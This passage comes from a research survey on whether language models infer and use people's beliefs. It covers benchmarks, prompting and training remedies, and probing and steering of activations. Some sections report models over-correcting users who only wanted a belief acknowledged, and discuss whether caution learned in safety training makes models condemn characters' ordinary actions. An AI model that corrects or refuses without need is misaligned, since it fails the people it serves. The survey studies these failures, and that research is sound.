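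They then tried a causal intervention, changing one input while holding the rest fixed. They gave models a correct description of the user's belief, the user's profile, or both. In another condition, they supplied a belief and profile from an unrelated case. The correct descriptions generally improved the solutions, and those from unrelated cases lowered the average score of every model tested.

So the content of the descriptions matters, not just the presence of some text about a user's mind. But a shuffled belief could do harm simply by being irrelevant, like a note about sesame paste added to a question about Python. A more precise test would change only the belief within a single case, so that the same error message came from a user who already knew which environment was active.

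Training helped too. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for better answers. They weighted the rewards as follows:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.25 × belief + 0.25 × profile + 0.4 × solution

With ten turns of history, the average solution score rose from 31.6 to 41.1. It rose by a similar amount on culture, from 24.8 to 33.8, although the training data contained no culture cases. In the certificate case, the trained model still described the developer's theory but then gave the correct diagnosis. The researchers picked this pair of answers from five runs for its clear contrast, so it may not be typical. They report no comparison with a model trained only on the solution reward, so it is unclear whether rewarding correct beliefs contributed to the improvement.

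A similar prompt also helped teams of agents that each held part of the evidence for a joint decision. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, improved from 71.5 to 79.2 on the HiddenBench benchmark. But the prompt also suggested asking targeted questions and sharing missing evidence, which would improve a discussion even if no agent thought about the others' beliefs.

### Adding bad advice to a task the model can solve

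A model can fail a BASIS case because the problem is too hard. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, reduce this confound by taking tasks from existing benchmarks and adding a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user, such as naming the wrong file as the source of the problem. The correct solution stays the same, so they can measure how much the suggestion lowers performance. The name refers to the "XY problem", in which a person needs help with Y but asks about X, their own attempted solution.

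The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed on two benchmarks, first without and then with the bad suggestion.

| Model | Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4 → 36.0 | 77.2 → 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5 → 44.9 | 78.0 → 70.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4 → 53.9 | 79.8 → 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 90.0 → 75.5 |
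| GPT 5.5 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 80.5 → 64.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost half of its score on the terminal tasks. Wu and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.8 as generally the most resistant model, but the comparison is uneven because the models received different misleading suggestions on the terminal tasks. Each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, which may have been especially convincing to it, while Claude and GPT received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the software fixes, where Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote all the suggestions, Claude and GPT lost more than any Gemini model.

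Trusting a user's diagnosis is sometimes reasonable, since users often know their own systems, but the agents in these tasks could check the suggestion before acting on it. In a set of customer-service tasks, scores fell by 11% to 37% even though the simulated user was instructed to give way if the agent objected. They fell further when the user demanded a detailed explanation before accepting a better solution. A general instruction to watch for XY problems recovered only part of the loss.

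*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models recognize a good answer with how well they write one. It contains 8,115 questions that rest on misconceptions. In one, the user wants to read XML files with regular expressions, a text-matching tool that breaks easily on such files, when an XML parser would work better. Models scored 0.75 to 0.92 on answering the literal request, but 0.33 to 0.71 on addressing the underlying need. When choosing between ready-made answers, they preferred the one that met the underlying need up to 84% of the time.

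This resembles the report-use gap, because models could recognize the better answer but often failed to write it. However, a multiple-choice question lists another approach, which a model has to think of when it writes its own answer. Stating the user's real aim in the prompt improved the written answers, but they remained worse than human ones.

The models identified the misconception at most 63% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% for human answers on technical forums. The comparison favors people because Yerukola and colleagues searched for forum threads where someone had already mentioned an XY problem.

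### Mistaken requests in real coding sessions

Ruan and colleagues checked how common such requests are by having software engineers read 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real exchanges between users and coding agents. The engineers judged the user's instruction complete and correct in 53 sessions, incomplete in 24, incorrect in 14, and both in 9. Following the instruction literally would not have fully solved the problem in any of the 47 sessions with flawed instructions.

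In 22 of the 47 sessions with flawed instructions, the agent followed the instruction literally. In 16, it asked for clarification but stayed within the user's mistaken framing. It recognized what was wrong and adapted in only 9 (19.1%).

The 47% covers all sessions with flawed instructions, whether or not the user held a false belief. In about half of these sessions, the instruction was only incomplete, and a user can leave out a requirement they know about. The engineers linked 42 of the 47 flawed instructions to the user's mental state but attributed only 25 to a limited view of the project. The other 17 involved preferences, past experience or expertise.

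The sample also excludes sessions of eight turns or fewer, so it probably contains too few requests that went smoothly. With only 47 flawed instructions, the true rate of successful adaptation could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. The engineers could see how each session turned out, but the agent had to respond without knowing this, so it may not have foreseen the trouble that following a bad instruction literally would cause.

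### Correcting a user who only wants to be understood

Every BASIS case contains a mistaken belief, so BASIS would not penalize an agent that distrusted all users. In real conversations, an agent can also err by correcting a belief that the user only wants it to acknowledge.

Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), an interview with the data scientist James Zou, gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that they believe people use only 10% of their brains, then asks it to say what fraction they believe people use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10%". Zou argues that a good adviser needs to understand what a person believes, even if the belief is false, to tailor advice to them.

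Zou and his coauthors measure this with a benchmark called KaBLE, which *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) used on an earlier set of models. A typical question is "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a summary of the team's later study of 24 models, reports that models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one.

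The reduction was only 1.6% when the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X". The newer models could therefore keep a false belief separate from the facts, but often failed to when the belief was the user's own.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) dispute what this failure means. They tested ten open-weight models on the same kind of question using 18 expressions, such as "I believe" and "I seriously doubt". For each expression, they subtracted accuracy on false claims from accuracy on true ones.

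| Expression | Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| I vaguely remember | +50 points |
| I am certain | +49 points |
| I believe | +28 points |
| I seriously doubt | −14 points |

The negative figure fits the pattern of the others, because a user who seriously doubts a true claim is mistaken, just like one who believes a false claim. In both cases, the models were worse at confirming what the user had said when it conflicted with the facts.

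The figure for "remember" is harder to interpret. Strictly speaking, a person can't remember something that never happened, so it is somewhat reasonable for a model not to confirm such a memory. But people can be certain of falsehoods, and the gap for certainty is almost as large.

Nguyen and Salim call the cause "task confusion", meaning that the model answers whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. On false claims, the models were 25.1% accurate when their written reasoning mainly checked the facts and 75.8% accurate otherwise. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction to the prompt that either required or forbade it. Averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% without an instruction, 37.2% when fact-checking was required and 80.7% when it was forbidden.

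Reducing one model's internal attention to the claim while it answered raised its accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71% when it had to confirm that the user held the belief. Its accuracy in judging whether those claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The effect was much smaller or absent in the other nine models.

Both teams agree that models often fail to acknowledge false beliefs. Zou says that current systems lack a complete and consistent mental model of the user. Nguyen and Salim's experiments suggest that models have much of this ability but that fact-checking interferes with it. The large effect of one instruction supports their view, at least for open-weight models, although accuracy still fell well short of 100%.

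Forbidding fact-checking would be a poor general solution because it could also suppress corrections that users need. Outside a multiple-choice test, a model can both acknowledge a belief and correct it, for example by telling the user that they believe the 10% figure and that the figure is a myth.

### Correcting an error without a request

Users may also need fact-checking they didn't ask for. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave models 500 paragraphs on established topics, each with one false statement among true ones. The paragraphs came with no request, and the test measured whether a model would point out the error. Another model, o3, scored the responses by deducting points from a maximum of ten.

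The 25 models from 2024 and 2025 scored 39.6% on average. GPT-5 with extended thinking scored 85.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 79.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.3% and o3-mini 12.6%. Most developers' models typically neither mentioned the false statement nor repeated it as true.

A model may score low because it didn't know the statement was false, rather than because it ignored the user's false belief. Sturgeon and colleagues did not separately test whether models knew this. The user's belief is also uncertain, since someone might paste in a paragraph without believing every sentence. Still, people who share a factual text usually want to know about an error in it, whatever they believe.

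Sturgeon and colleagues also tried different general instructions on nine models from 2026. Telling a model to support the user's autonomy rather than to follow requests directly raised its score for correcting misinformation by an average of only 2.8 points, compared with 30.1 points for leaving important decisions to the user. Neither instruction mentioned false claims, so one that did might have a larger effect.

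A model that always checked facts would do well on this test and badly on KaBLE. Neither benchmark alone can show whether a model can identify when a correction would help.

### When saying nothing is the right use of a belief

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot in a simulated home to test when to intervene. In one scenario, an apple is in the refrigerator, but a man named David believes it is somewhere else. The robot should do nothing while this false belief doesn't affect him. Once the belief stops David from finding the apple, the robot should bring it to him.

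At each moment, the robot outputs either a helpful action or "none". Choosing well requires tracking where the apple is, where David thinks it is, and whether the difference is getting in his way. The robot may therefore be using David's belief even when it outputs "none", because it may have detected that he is wrong but is doing something else.

A robot that never noticed a person's false belief would also stay silent, so one correct silence is weak evidence that the robot recognized the belief. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often a system intervened at the right time when someone needed help, and how often it stayed silent throughout when nobody did.

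| System | Intervened in time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| OneThinker | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

OneThinker, a model for reasoning about videos, stayed silent in every episode. It scored perfectly on silence but never helped anyone, so its average over the two measures was 50%. GPT-5.4 was also silent most of the time, but it intervened in time in 10.6% of the episodes where someone needed help and intervened in only 0.5% of those where nobody did.

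Zhang and colleagues built MindClaw around a language model. The system keeps one table of where objects are and another of where each person believes they are. When the two differ, it checks whether the false belief is blocking the person's task before it acts. It still missed most of the moments when someone needed help.

Without the table of beliefs, MindClaw completed no tasks and failed to start an action in 76% of the cases that called for one.

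## What restores the use of a reported belief

MindClaw depended on a written table of who believed what. Researchers have tried lighter kinds of help on models that report a belief correctly but then don't use it. They have repeated a model's own answer back to it, hinted that beliefs matter, shown it a solved example, and trained it briefly. Each of these supplies something different, so the ones that work are evidence about what the model was missing.

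### Five possible causes

A model that says Mary doesn't know about the mold, but then predicts that she will report it, could be going wrong in at least five ways.

| Possible cause | In Mary's story | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge replaces the character's | The model has read about the mold and predicts as if Mary had too | Changing or removing the hidden fact changes the prediction |
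| The later question lacks a cue | Only the awareness question draws attention to what Mary knows | A hint to consider awareness helps, even without the answer |
| The model never works out the belief in the later run | The second prompt doesn't contain the earlier "no" | Repeating the "no" helps |
| The extra step is hard | The model has the "no" but can't get from there to "she will pay" | Errors remain when the prompt states the belief |
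| Training favors cautious answers | The model prefers the option in which someone reports a danger | Errors grow with the danger, and appear or worsen after safety training |

Several of these problems can occur at once, and one remedy can address more than one of them. A mental-state reminder repeats the model's earlier "no", but it also cues the model that Mary's awareness matters. If the reminder works, the model may have been missing either the belief or the cue. A hint that doesn't repeat the answer helps separate these possibilities.

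### Reminders and hints on SimpleToM

Gu and colleagues reminded models of their earlier answers by placing the awareness question and the model's own answer, right or wrong, before the next question. They also changed the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, and asked models to reason step by step. In some versions, they told models to "think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of".

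The table shows the percentage of correct answers on behavior, then on judgment.

| Help | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| System prompt: consider mental states | 47.3 / 14.9 | 64.5 / 9.9 | 68.9 / 27.1 |
| The same, with the awareness hint | 68.6 / 20.5 | 83.3 / 15.4 | 88.9 / 52.2 |
| Step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
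| Step by step, with the awareness hint | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Reminder, step by step and hint | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

The reminder brought Claude's behavior score to within a point of its awareness score of 97.9%. Once reminded of the "no" answer, Claude could usually infer "she will pay" from "she doesn't know", so that extra step can't have been the main obstacle in Claude's case.

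Judgment is different, because GPT-4o still condemned the character's action in most stories even when reminded of its own statement that the character was unaware. It scored 86.7% when it reasoned step by step with the hint, although this prompt never told it whether the character was aware. It scored only 39.2% when it reasoned without the hint, and 20.5% with the hint but no reasoning. So GPT-4o could work out the character's awareness and apply it to a judgment, but it needed both step-by-step reasoning and a hint about what to consider.

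Longer reasoning does not replace the hint. The reasoning model o1-preview wrote an average of 536 tokens (word pieces) per behavior question without the hint and got 84.1% right. The three models in the table wrote between 230 and 298 tokens with the hint, and all three scored higher.

A reminder also helps little when the answer it repeats is wrong. GPT-3.5 usually answered the awareness question incorrectly, and the reminder raised its behavior score only from 7.6% to 12.2%.

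### The snake in the toolbox

GPT-4o's reasoning about Emily's toolbox shows where an unprompted chain of thought can go wrong. It starts with the venomous snake in the toolbox, then includes what the neighbor sees, which is Emily carrying the toolbox. Both points are correct, and together they are enough to conclude that the neighbor doesn't know about the snake.

GPT-4o never draws that conclusion. Instead, it compares how safe the two options are for the neighbor. Offering to help would expose the neighbor to a bite, while animal control could deal with the snake safely. This reasoning would be a good answer if the question were what the neighbor should do, given the snake.

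With the awareness hint, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbor did not know about the snake. It added that keeping away would be appropriate for someone who knew, and concluded that the neighbor would probably offer to help.

The hint isn't always enough to make a model commit to a belief. Even with it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found fault with William's coworker and wrote that the story didn't say whether the coworker knew about the spider bite. When Gu and colleagues added a reminder of Claude's earlier answer that the coworker was unaware, Claude started from that answer and called the invitation reasonable.

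The researchers picked both examples to illustrate a point, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer. But the scores are consistent with the examples, since all three models did best on judgment when given both the hint and the reminder.

### Solved examples and extra training

Saxena and colleagues set out two hypotheses about the gap. Under the capacity-limitation hypothesis, a model lacks some of the reasoning needed to turn a mental state into a prediction. Under the latent-competence hypothesis, it has the relevant social knowledge but doesn't apply it consistently when prompted in the usual way. Closing the gap would take more capable models under the first hypothesis and better ways of using existing models under the second.

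To investigate, they gave three fairly small models a solved example, which was a behavior question from the same kind of situation along with its correct answer. They used it in two ways. In "matched in-context learning", the example simply appears in the prompt. In "test-time training", the model takes three training steps on the example before it answers the new question. These steps change only a small set of added weights, which the researchers reset for each question. With one example and two options, the training minimizes

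loss = −log [ p(right) / (p(right) + p(wrong)) ]

where p is the probability that the model gives to the text of each option. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the wrong answer to the right one.

The table again shows behavior, then judgment.

| Help | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 / 26.2 | 50.7 / 74.0 | 69.6 / 3.1 |
| Step by step | 32.7 / 38.3 | 46.6 / 74.4 | 71.8 / 8.0 |
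| Reminder | 63.2 / 34.0 | 62.0 / 85.4 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| Solved example in the prompt | 66.0 / 14.0 | 60.5 / 45.4 | 73.4 / 26.8 |
| Training on the example | 37.1 / 26.4 | 55.0 / 74.5 | 71.4 / 5.3 |
| Reminder and training | 69.7 / 33.7 | 66.4 / 86.4 | 77.3 / 18.7 |

Most of Llama's improvement came from the reminder, which raised its behavior score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Training added another 6.5 points on behavior but none on judgment.

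The solved example more than doubled Llama's behavior score but cut its judgment score almost in half, and Qwen's judgment score also fell sharply. Both questions depend on the character's ignorance, so an example that taught a model to take ignorance into account should have improved both scores. Llama and Qwen may instead have learned something narrower, such as which kind of option is right when the question is about behavior. gpt-oss-20B improved on both questions, though its judgment score started at almost zero. That score rose further, to 42.2%, when the example came from a different kind of situation.

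Whether examples help more in the prompt or in training depends on the model. On Hi-ToM, a benchmark with questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, Llama's score rose from 41.4% to 60.3% with examples in the prompt and to 54.4% with training. gpt-oss-20B scored 47.3% with training and 39.5% with examples in the prompt.

### Why an improvement doesn't prove that the knowledge was there

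A student who fails an algebra problem, then solves it after seeing a similar one worked out, may have remembered the method or may have just learned it. Saxena and colleagues accept that the same doubt applies to a model, and conclude only that ordinary prompting understates what a model can achieve.

The doubt is serious for SimpleToM because the correct behavior is always what an uninformed person would do. One solved example could therefore teach a model to pick the ordinary action over the alarmed one without reasoning about beliefs. In a control condition, the researchers trained Llama to predict the words of the example story without the answer, and its overall score barely moved, from 51.5% to 51.7%. With the answer, it rose to 54.2%, so the gain came from information the model had just received.

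The reminder is better evidence for latent competence, since it only repeats something the model had already worked out. But Llama's reminder was "no" in about 99% of stories, so a model could do well by learning to predict the ordinary action after a "no". Stories with informed characters would settle this, because the reminder would then be "yes" and a model that uses it properly should switch its prediction.

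Continued failure is just as hard to interpret, because a different kind of help might have worked. DynToM, another benchmark in the study, follows two people through five scenes. In one case, Henry suspects some hotel guests, learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, and later finds that a staff member has been manipulating inventory records. The model has to say how his belief changed. When Saxena and colleagues supplied a table of the correct mental states in every scene, Llama's overall score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, with chance at about 14%. The same model reached 32.6% with solved examples instead of the table, so the small gain from the table isn't clear evidence that the extra step of using the beliefs is hard.

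### Two sets of scores for the same model

Gu et al. and Saxena et al. both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on all 1,147 stories without any help, and their results differ by up to 50 points.

| Model and study | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gu and colleagues | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama, Saxena and colleagues | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen, Gu and colleagues | 76.4% | 25.3% | 23.4% |
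| Qwen, Saxena and colleagues | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% |

The studies' results may differ because they score answers differently. In the Gu study, the model writes "(A)" or "(B)". In the Saxena study, the researchers instead add up the log probabilities the model gives to each token of an option, and count the option with the higher total as its answer. Each extra token can only lower the total, so this method tends to favor short options.

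A preference for short options could explain some of Qwen's higher scores, because the right answer was often the shorter one. "Reasonable" is shorter than "not reasonable", and "pay for the chips" is shorter than "report the moldy chips". But the same preference would have raised Llama's scores too, and they fell.

Llama's judgment score of 54.6% may instead come from a tendency to choose one letter whatever the question. The order of the options varies between stories, so a model with this tendency would score about 50%. Scoring the text of the options rather than their letters would remove this effect and reveal any preference for "not reasonable", which the much larger Llama-3.1-405B clearly has.

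The reminder results fit this idea. With a reminder, Llama scored similarly in the two studies, with 59.8% and 63.2% on behavior and 27.2% and 34.0% on judgment. The studies therefore disagree mostly about how Llama performs without a reminder. That disagreement still affects the conclusion, because the reminder lowered Llama's overall score by 2 points in one study and raised it by 14 in the other.

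Scoring may not account for the whole difference, because the prompts also differed and Gu and colleagues used a version of Llama labeled "Turbo". To isolate the effect of scoring, a team would have to score the same prompts both ways, and neither did.

### The effect of the word "thinks"

A hint about mental states can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) shows this with a version of the false-belief test that also includes true beliefs. John is either away or watching when someone moves his book. The model then completes either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John goes to get the book from the", and the researchers check which location it assigns a higher probability.

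The tests covered 17 open-weight models. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, OLMo 2, at the end of its initial training. OLMo 2's training data is public, and a search of it found none of the test stories.

| OLMo 2 size | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
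| 7 billion | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% |
| 13 billion | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% |

The "thinks" sentence tests whether the model can report a belief, and the "goes to get" sentence tests whether it can predict behavior. If the test contained only false beliefs, the 13-billion-parameter model would have a report-use gap of 39.6 points, and a researcher might conclude that it knew what John believed but couldn't use it. With true beliefs, the gap is −70.8 points. "Thinks" pushes the model towards the old location even when John has watched the book being moved. Averaged over both kinds of story, the model is more accurate without the word (71.9%) than with it (56.3%).

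The likely reason is how people use "thinks". A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would usually say that Alex "knows" it. Saying that Alex "thinks" so hints that it may be untrue. A model can learn this association from text, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* found that people show the same bias. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also extracted the average difference that "thinks" makes to a model's internal activations. Adding this difference to the activations for the other sentence generally shifted the answers in the same direction as the word itself did.

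Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found the same bias even in answers about the person who moved the object. That person always knows where the object is, but the wording still influenced the answers of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

Rivière and Jones report that later training helped most on false-belief stories without "thinks", which best test whether a model infers the belief on its own. Across the 17 models, instruction training also reduced the influence of the wording, but training for reasoning increased it.

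SimpleToM's awareness question doesn't contain "thinks", so these figures don't apply to it directly. But its hint tells the model to consider what each person is "not aware of", and every main character in its stories is unaware of something. The hint would produce the same gains if it merely made models assume ignorance rather than reason about it. GPT-4o's answer about the toolbox is some evidence of reasoning, because it gave a correct reason for the neighbor's ignorance. The same objection applies to the guided prompt in BASIS, where the users are always mistaken.

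### When the model knows what the character cannot

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) includes informed characters, which SimpleToM lacks. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning about someone who knows less.

In one scene, a model plays a game character who doesn't understand Spanish. Two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character what they said. The model's input contains the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages that the character knows. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, which makes it possible to subtract lucky guesses:

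net use = share of replies naming the scene's own hidden fact − share naming the twin's

In 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang asked in a separate request whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Net use was still 68 points in the scenes where models answered correctly.

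Sometimes a single reply contradicts itself. A character who had overheard a conversation about an envelope said, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." The model had inferred and stated the character's ignorance, so neither a missing cue nor a missing belief can explain the second sentence.

The hidden fact also affected what characters did. Four models chose which of two places a character would search. Changing only the place named in the hidden fact raised the share of searches in the newly named place by 49 to 63 percentage points. This is strong evidence that a model's own knowledge can replace a character's, at least in role-play.

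The most effective remedy was Zhang's, which replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away". Average net use fell from 60.7 points to zero. This drop was almost guaranteed, because a model can't reveal a fact it never received. The more useful result is that characters kept using the information they were entitled to.

Prompts did worse on that point. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, but it also made characters 9 points less likely to use information they did have. Asking models to filter the scene themselves could be even worse. Qwen3.8-27B reduced one event to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when its character spoke Japanese. These prompts worked partly by making models assume ignorance, which SimpleToM can't detect.

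Asking the model to first list what the character could perceive cut net use of the hidden facts by 65% on average, with little loss of permitted information. The benefit depended on whether the list left out the hidden facts. Four models wrote lists without them and then revealed almost none in their responses. GLM-4.7-Flash included them in 91% of its lists when the speech was in a language the character didn't know.

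Training on fiction may be part of the cause. When models wrote the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character, they revealed only about 6 points less. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes what the characters have missed, so models have been trained on many examples of omniscient narration.

The stronger models of late 2026 mostly avoid the problem. In the main conditions, net use was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and at most 5.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the scene only listed the character's languages, but 3 with more reasoning effort. Success can also depend on the format of the input. Arranging the same kind of scene differently raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points, and changing only the layout of the scene data raised the open model Gemma-4-31B from 0 to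 62.

### Whether models are just being cautious

A model might send the neighbor to call animal control, or call it unreasonable to buy moldy chips, because it is cautious or because it judges each action by its outcome. Caution looks like a good explanation for gpt-oss-20B, which rated only 3.1% of the characters' actions as reasonable, but a model that judged by outcomes would give the same answers regardless of what its training had taught it about risk.

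Caution is a poor general explanation for these mistakes. Models also make them about a book in a box, where neither answer is safer, and a character who repeats an overheard secret is not being cautious. GPT-4o dropped its cautious answer about the snake as soon as it considered what the neighbor knew.

Caution learned in safety training may still contribute to the harsh judgments on SimpleToM. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Saxena and colleagues compared a model before and after that training. The data for an easier test already exist, because Gu and colleagues had two models rate each story's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and released the ratings with the stories. If caution is responsible, models should condemn the buyer of contaminated food more often than the equally unaware buyer of a noisy fridge.

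## Beliefs that can be read from activations but may not guide the output

A mental-state reminder states a belief in the model's input. But the model may already represent that belief in a form that doesn't affect its answer, which is one of the explanations van Duijn and colleagues listed. To test this explanation, researchers have to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

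### How a probe works

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, separates two claims: that a language model infers what the author of a text, or a person mentioned in it, believes, and that this inference affects what the model writes next. Andreas illustrates both with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles that did not identify their authors.

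To test the first claim, Andreas used a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. The researcher runs the model on many texts, records the activations at a chosen point, and labels each text with the correct answer (here, the type of author). For a yes-or-no label, a simple probe calculates

p = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, and the language model stays the same. The researcher then measures accuracy on new texts. A three-way version of this probe identified the type of author 98% of the time from the activations at the fifth statement.

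To test the second claim, Andreas replaced the model's starting activations with the average from articles by the first type of author. The model then wrote that author's statements 89% of the time.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

The probe's 98% accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text alone identifies the author almost as often. Suppose the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything will write five statements in a row from a single set 1 time in 16. A program that read just the five statements would misidentify the author only in those cases, so its accuracy would be 1 − (1/3 × 1/16), or 97.9%.

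Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is what a simple part of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is the best prediction possible from the whole input:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that scores at or below the floor gives no evidence that the model inferred anything. A probe can't score above the ceiling, because the model computes its activations from the input and can't add information about the person that the input lacks.

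Even when a probe scores well above the baseline, the result shows only that the activations contain the information. Activations carry many facts about a text, and later layers may use only some of them, so a probe can rely on a part of the activations that the rest of the model doesn't use.

### Editing activations

Researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. They can push the activations in a chosen direction (steering) or replace them with activations from a run on a different text. As a control, they make a random change of the same size. If the chosen edit changes the output as predicted and the random one doesn't, the information where they made the edit can influence the output.

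A failed edit is harder to interpret, because an edit along a probe's direction can fail even when the model uses the information. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found in three models that the best direction for reading a property is often not the best one for changing it. In Gemma, an open model from Google, steering along one direction changed the model's answers even though that direction hardly separated true from false statements (it scored 0.596, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Steering along the kind of direction a probe learns had almost no effect on truthfulness.

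### Beliefs of people in stories

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, applied both methods to false-belief stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They gave Mistral-7B each version, followed by a statement that the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

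Each version of the story comes with one statement that Noor believes and one that she doesn't, so a probe that detected only whether she saw the swap would score 50%, no better than chance.

The probes read from attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

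Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads. Pushing them towards "Noor believes this" did almost nothing, even though the belief could be read from those heads. Pushing them along a direction that combined "Noor believes this" with "this is false" worked. The table shows accuracy before and after the second edit, with directions found separately for each kind of question.

| Model and question | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
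|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, belief | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
| Mistral-7B, behavior | 92% → 88% | 30% → 41% | 26% → 31% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-7B, behavior | 77% → 75% | 48% → 60% | 31% → 39% |

Mistral became much better at reporting beliefs. DeepSeek mostly became more likely to answer as if the character was mistaken, an effect the word "thinks" also has. As a result, it barely improved at getting both versions of a story right.

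Behavior predictions changed less, and Mistral still got most of the false-belief ones wrong. But when Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found with belief questions to behavior questions, false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40% for Mistral and from 48% to 57% for DeepSeek. This is some evidence that the models use the same internal information to report a character's belief and to predict the character's behavior. Both models are small and old. All the questions were about characters, so the experiment didn't test how a model treats its own user.

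### The lookback mechanism

A later study traced how a model arrives at a belief report. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used short stories in which two people each fill an opaque container. Suppose Bob fills one with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes hers contains. The researchers' account for Llama-3-70B has four steps:

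1. The model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and her container alongside the mark "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their marks to find "second drink".
4. It uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

The last two steps are "lookbacks". In each, the model has placed one copy of a mark next to some information and another where it will need that information. The model then retrieves the information by matching the two copies.

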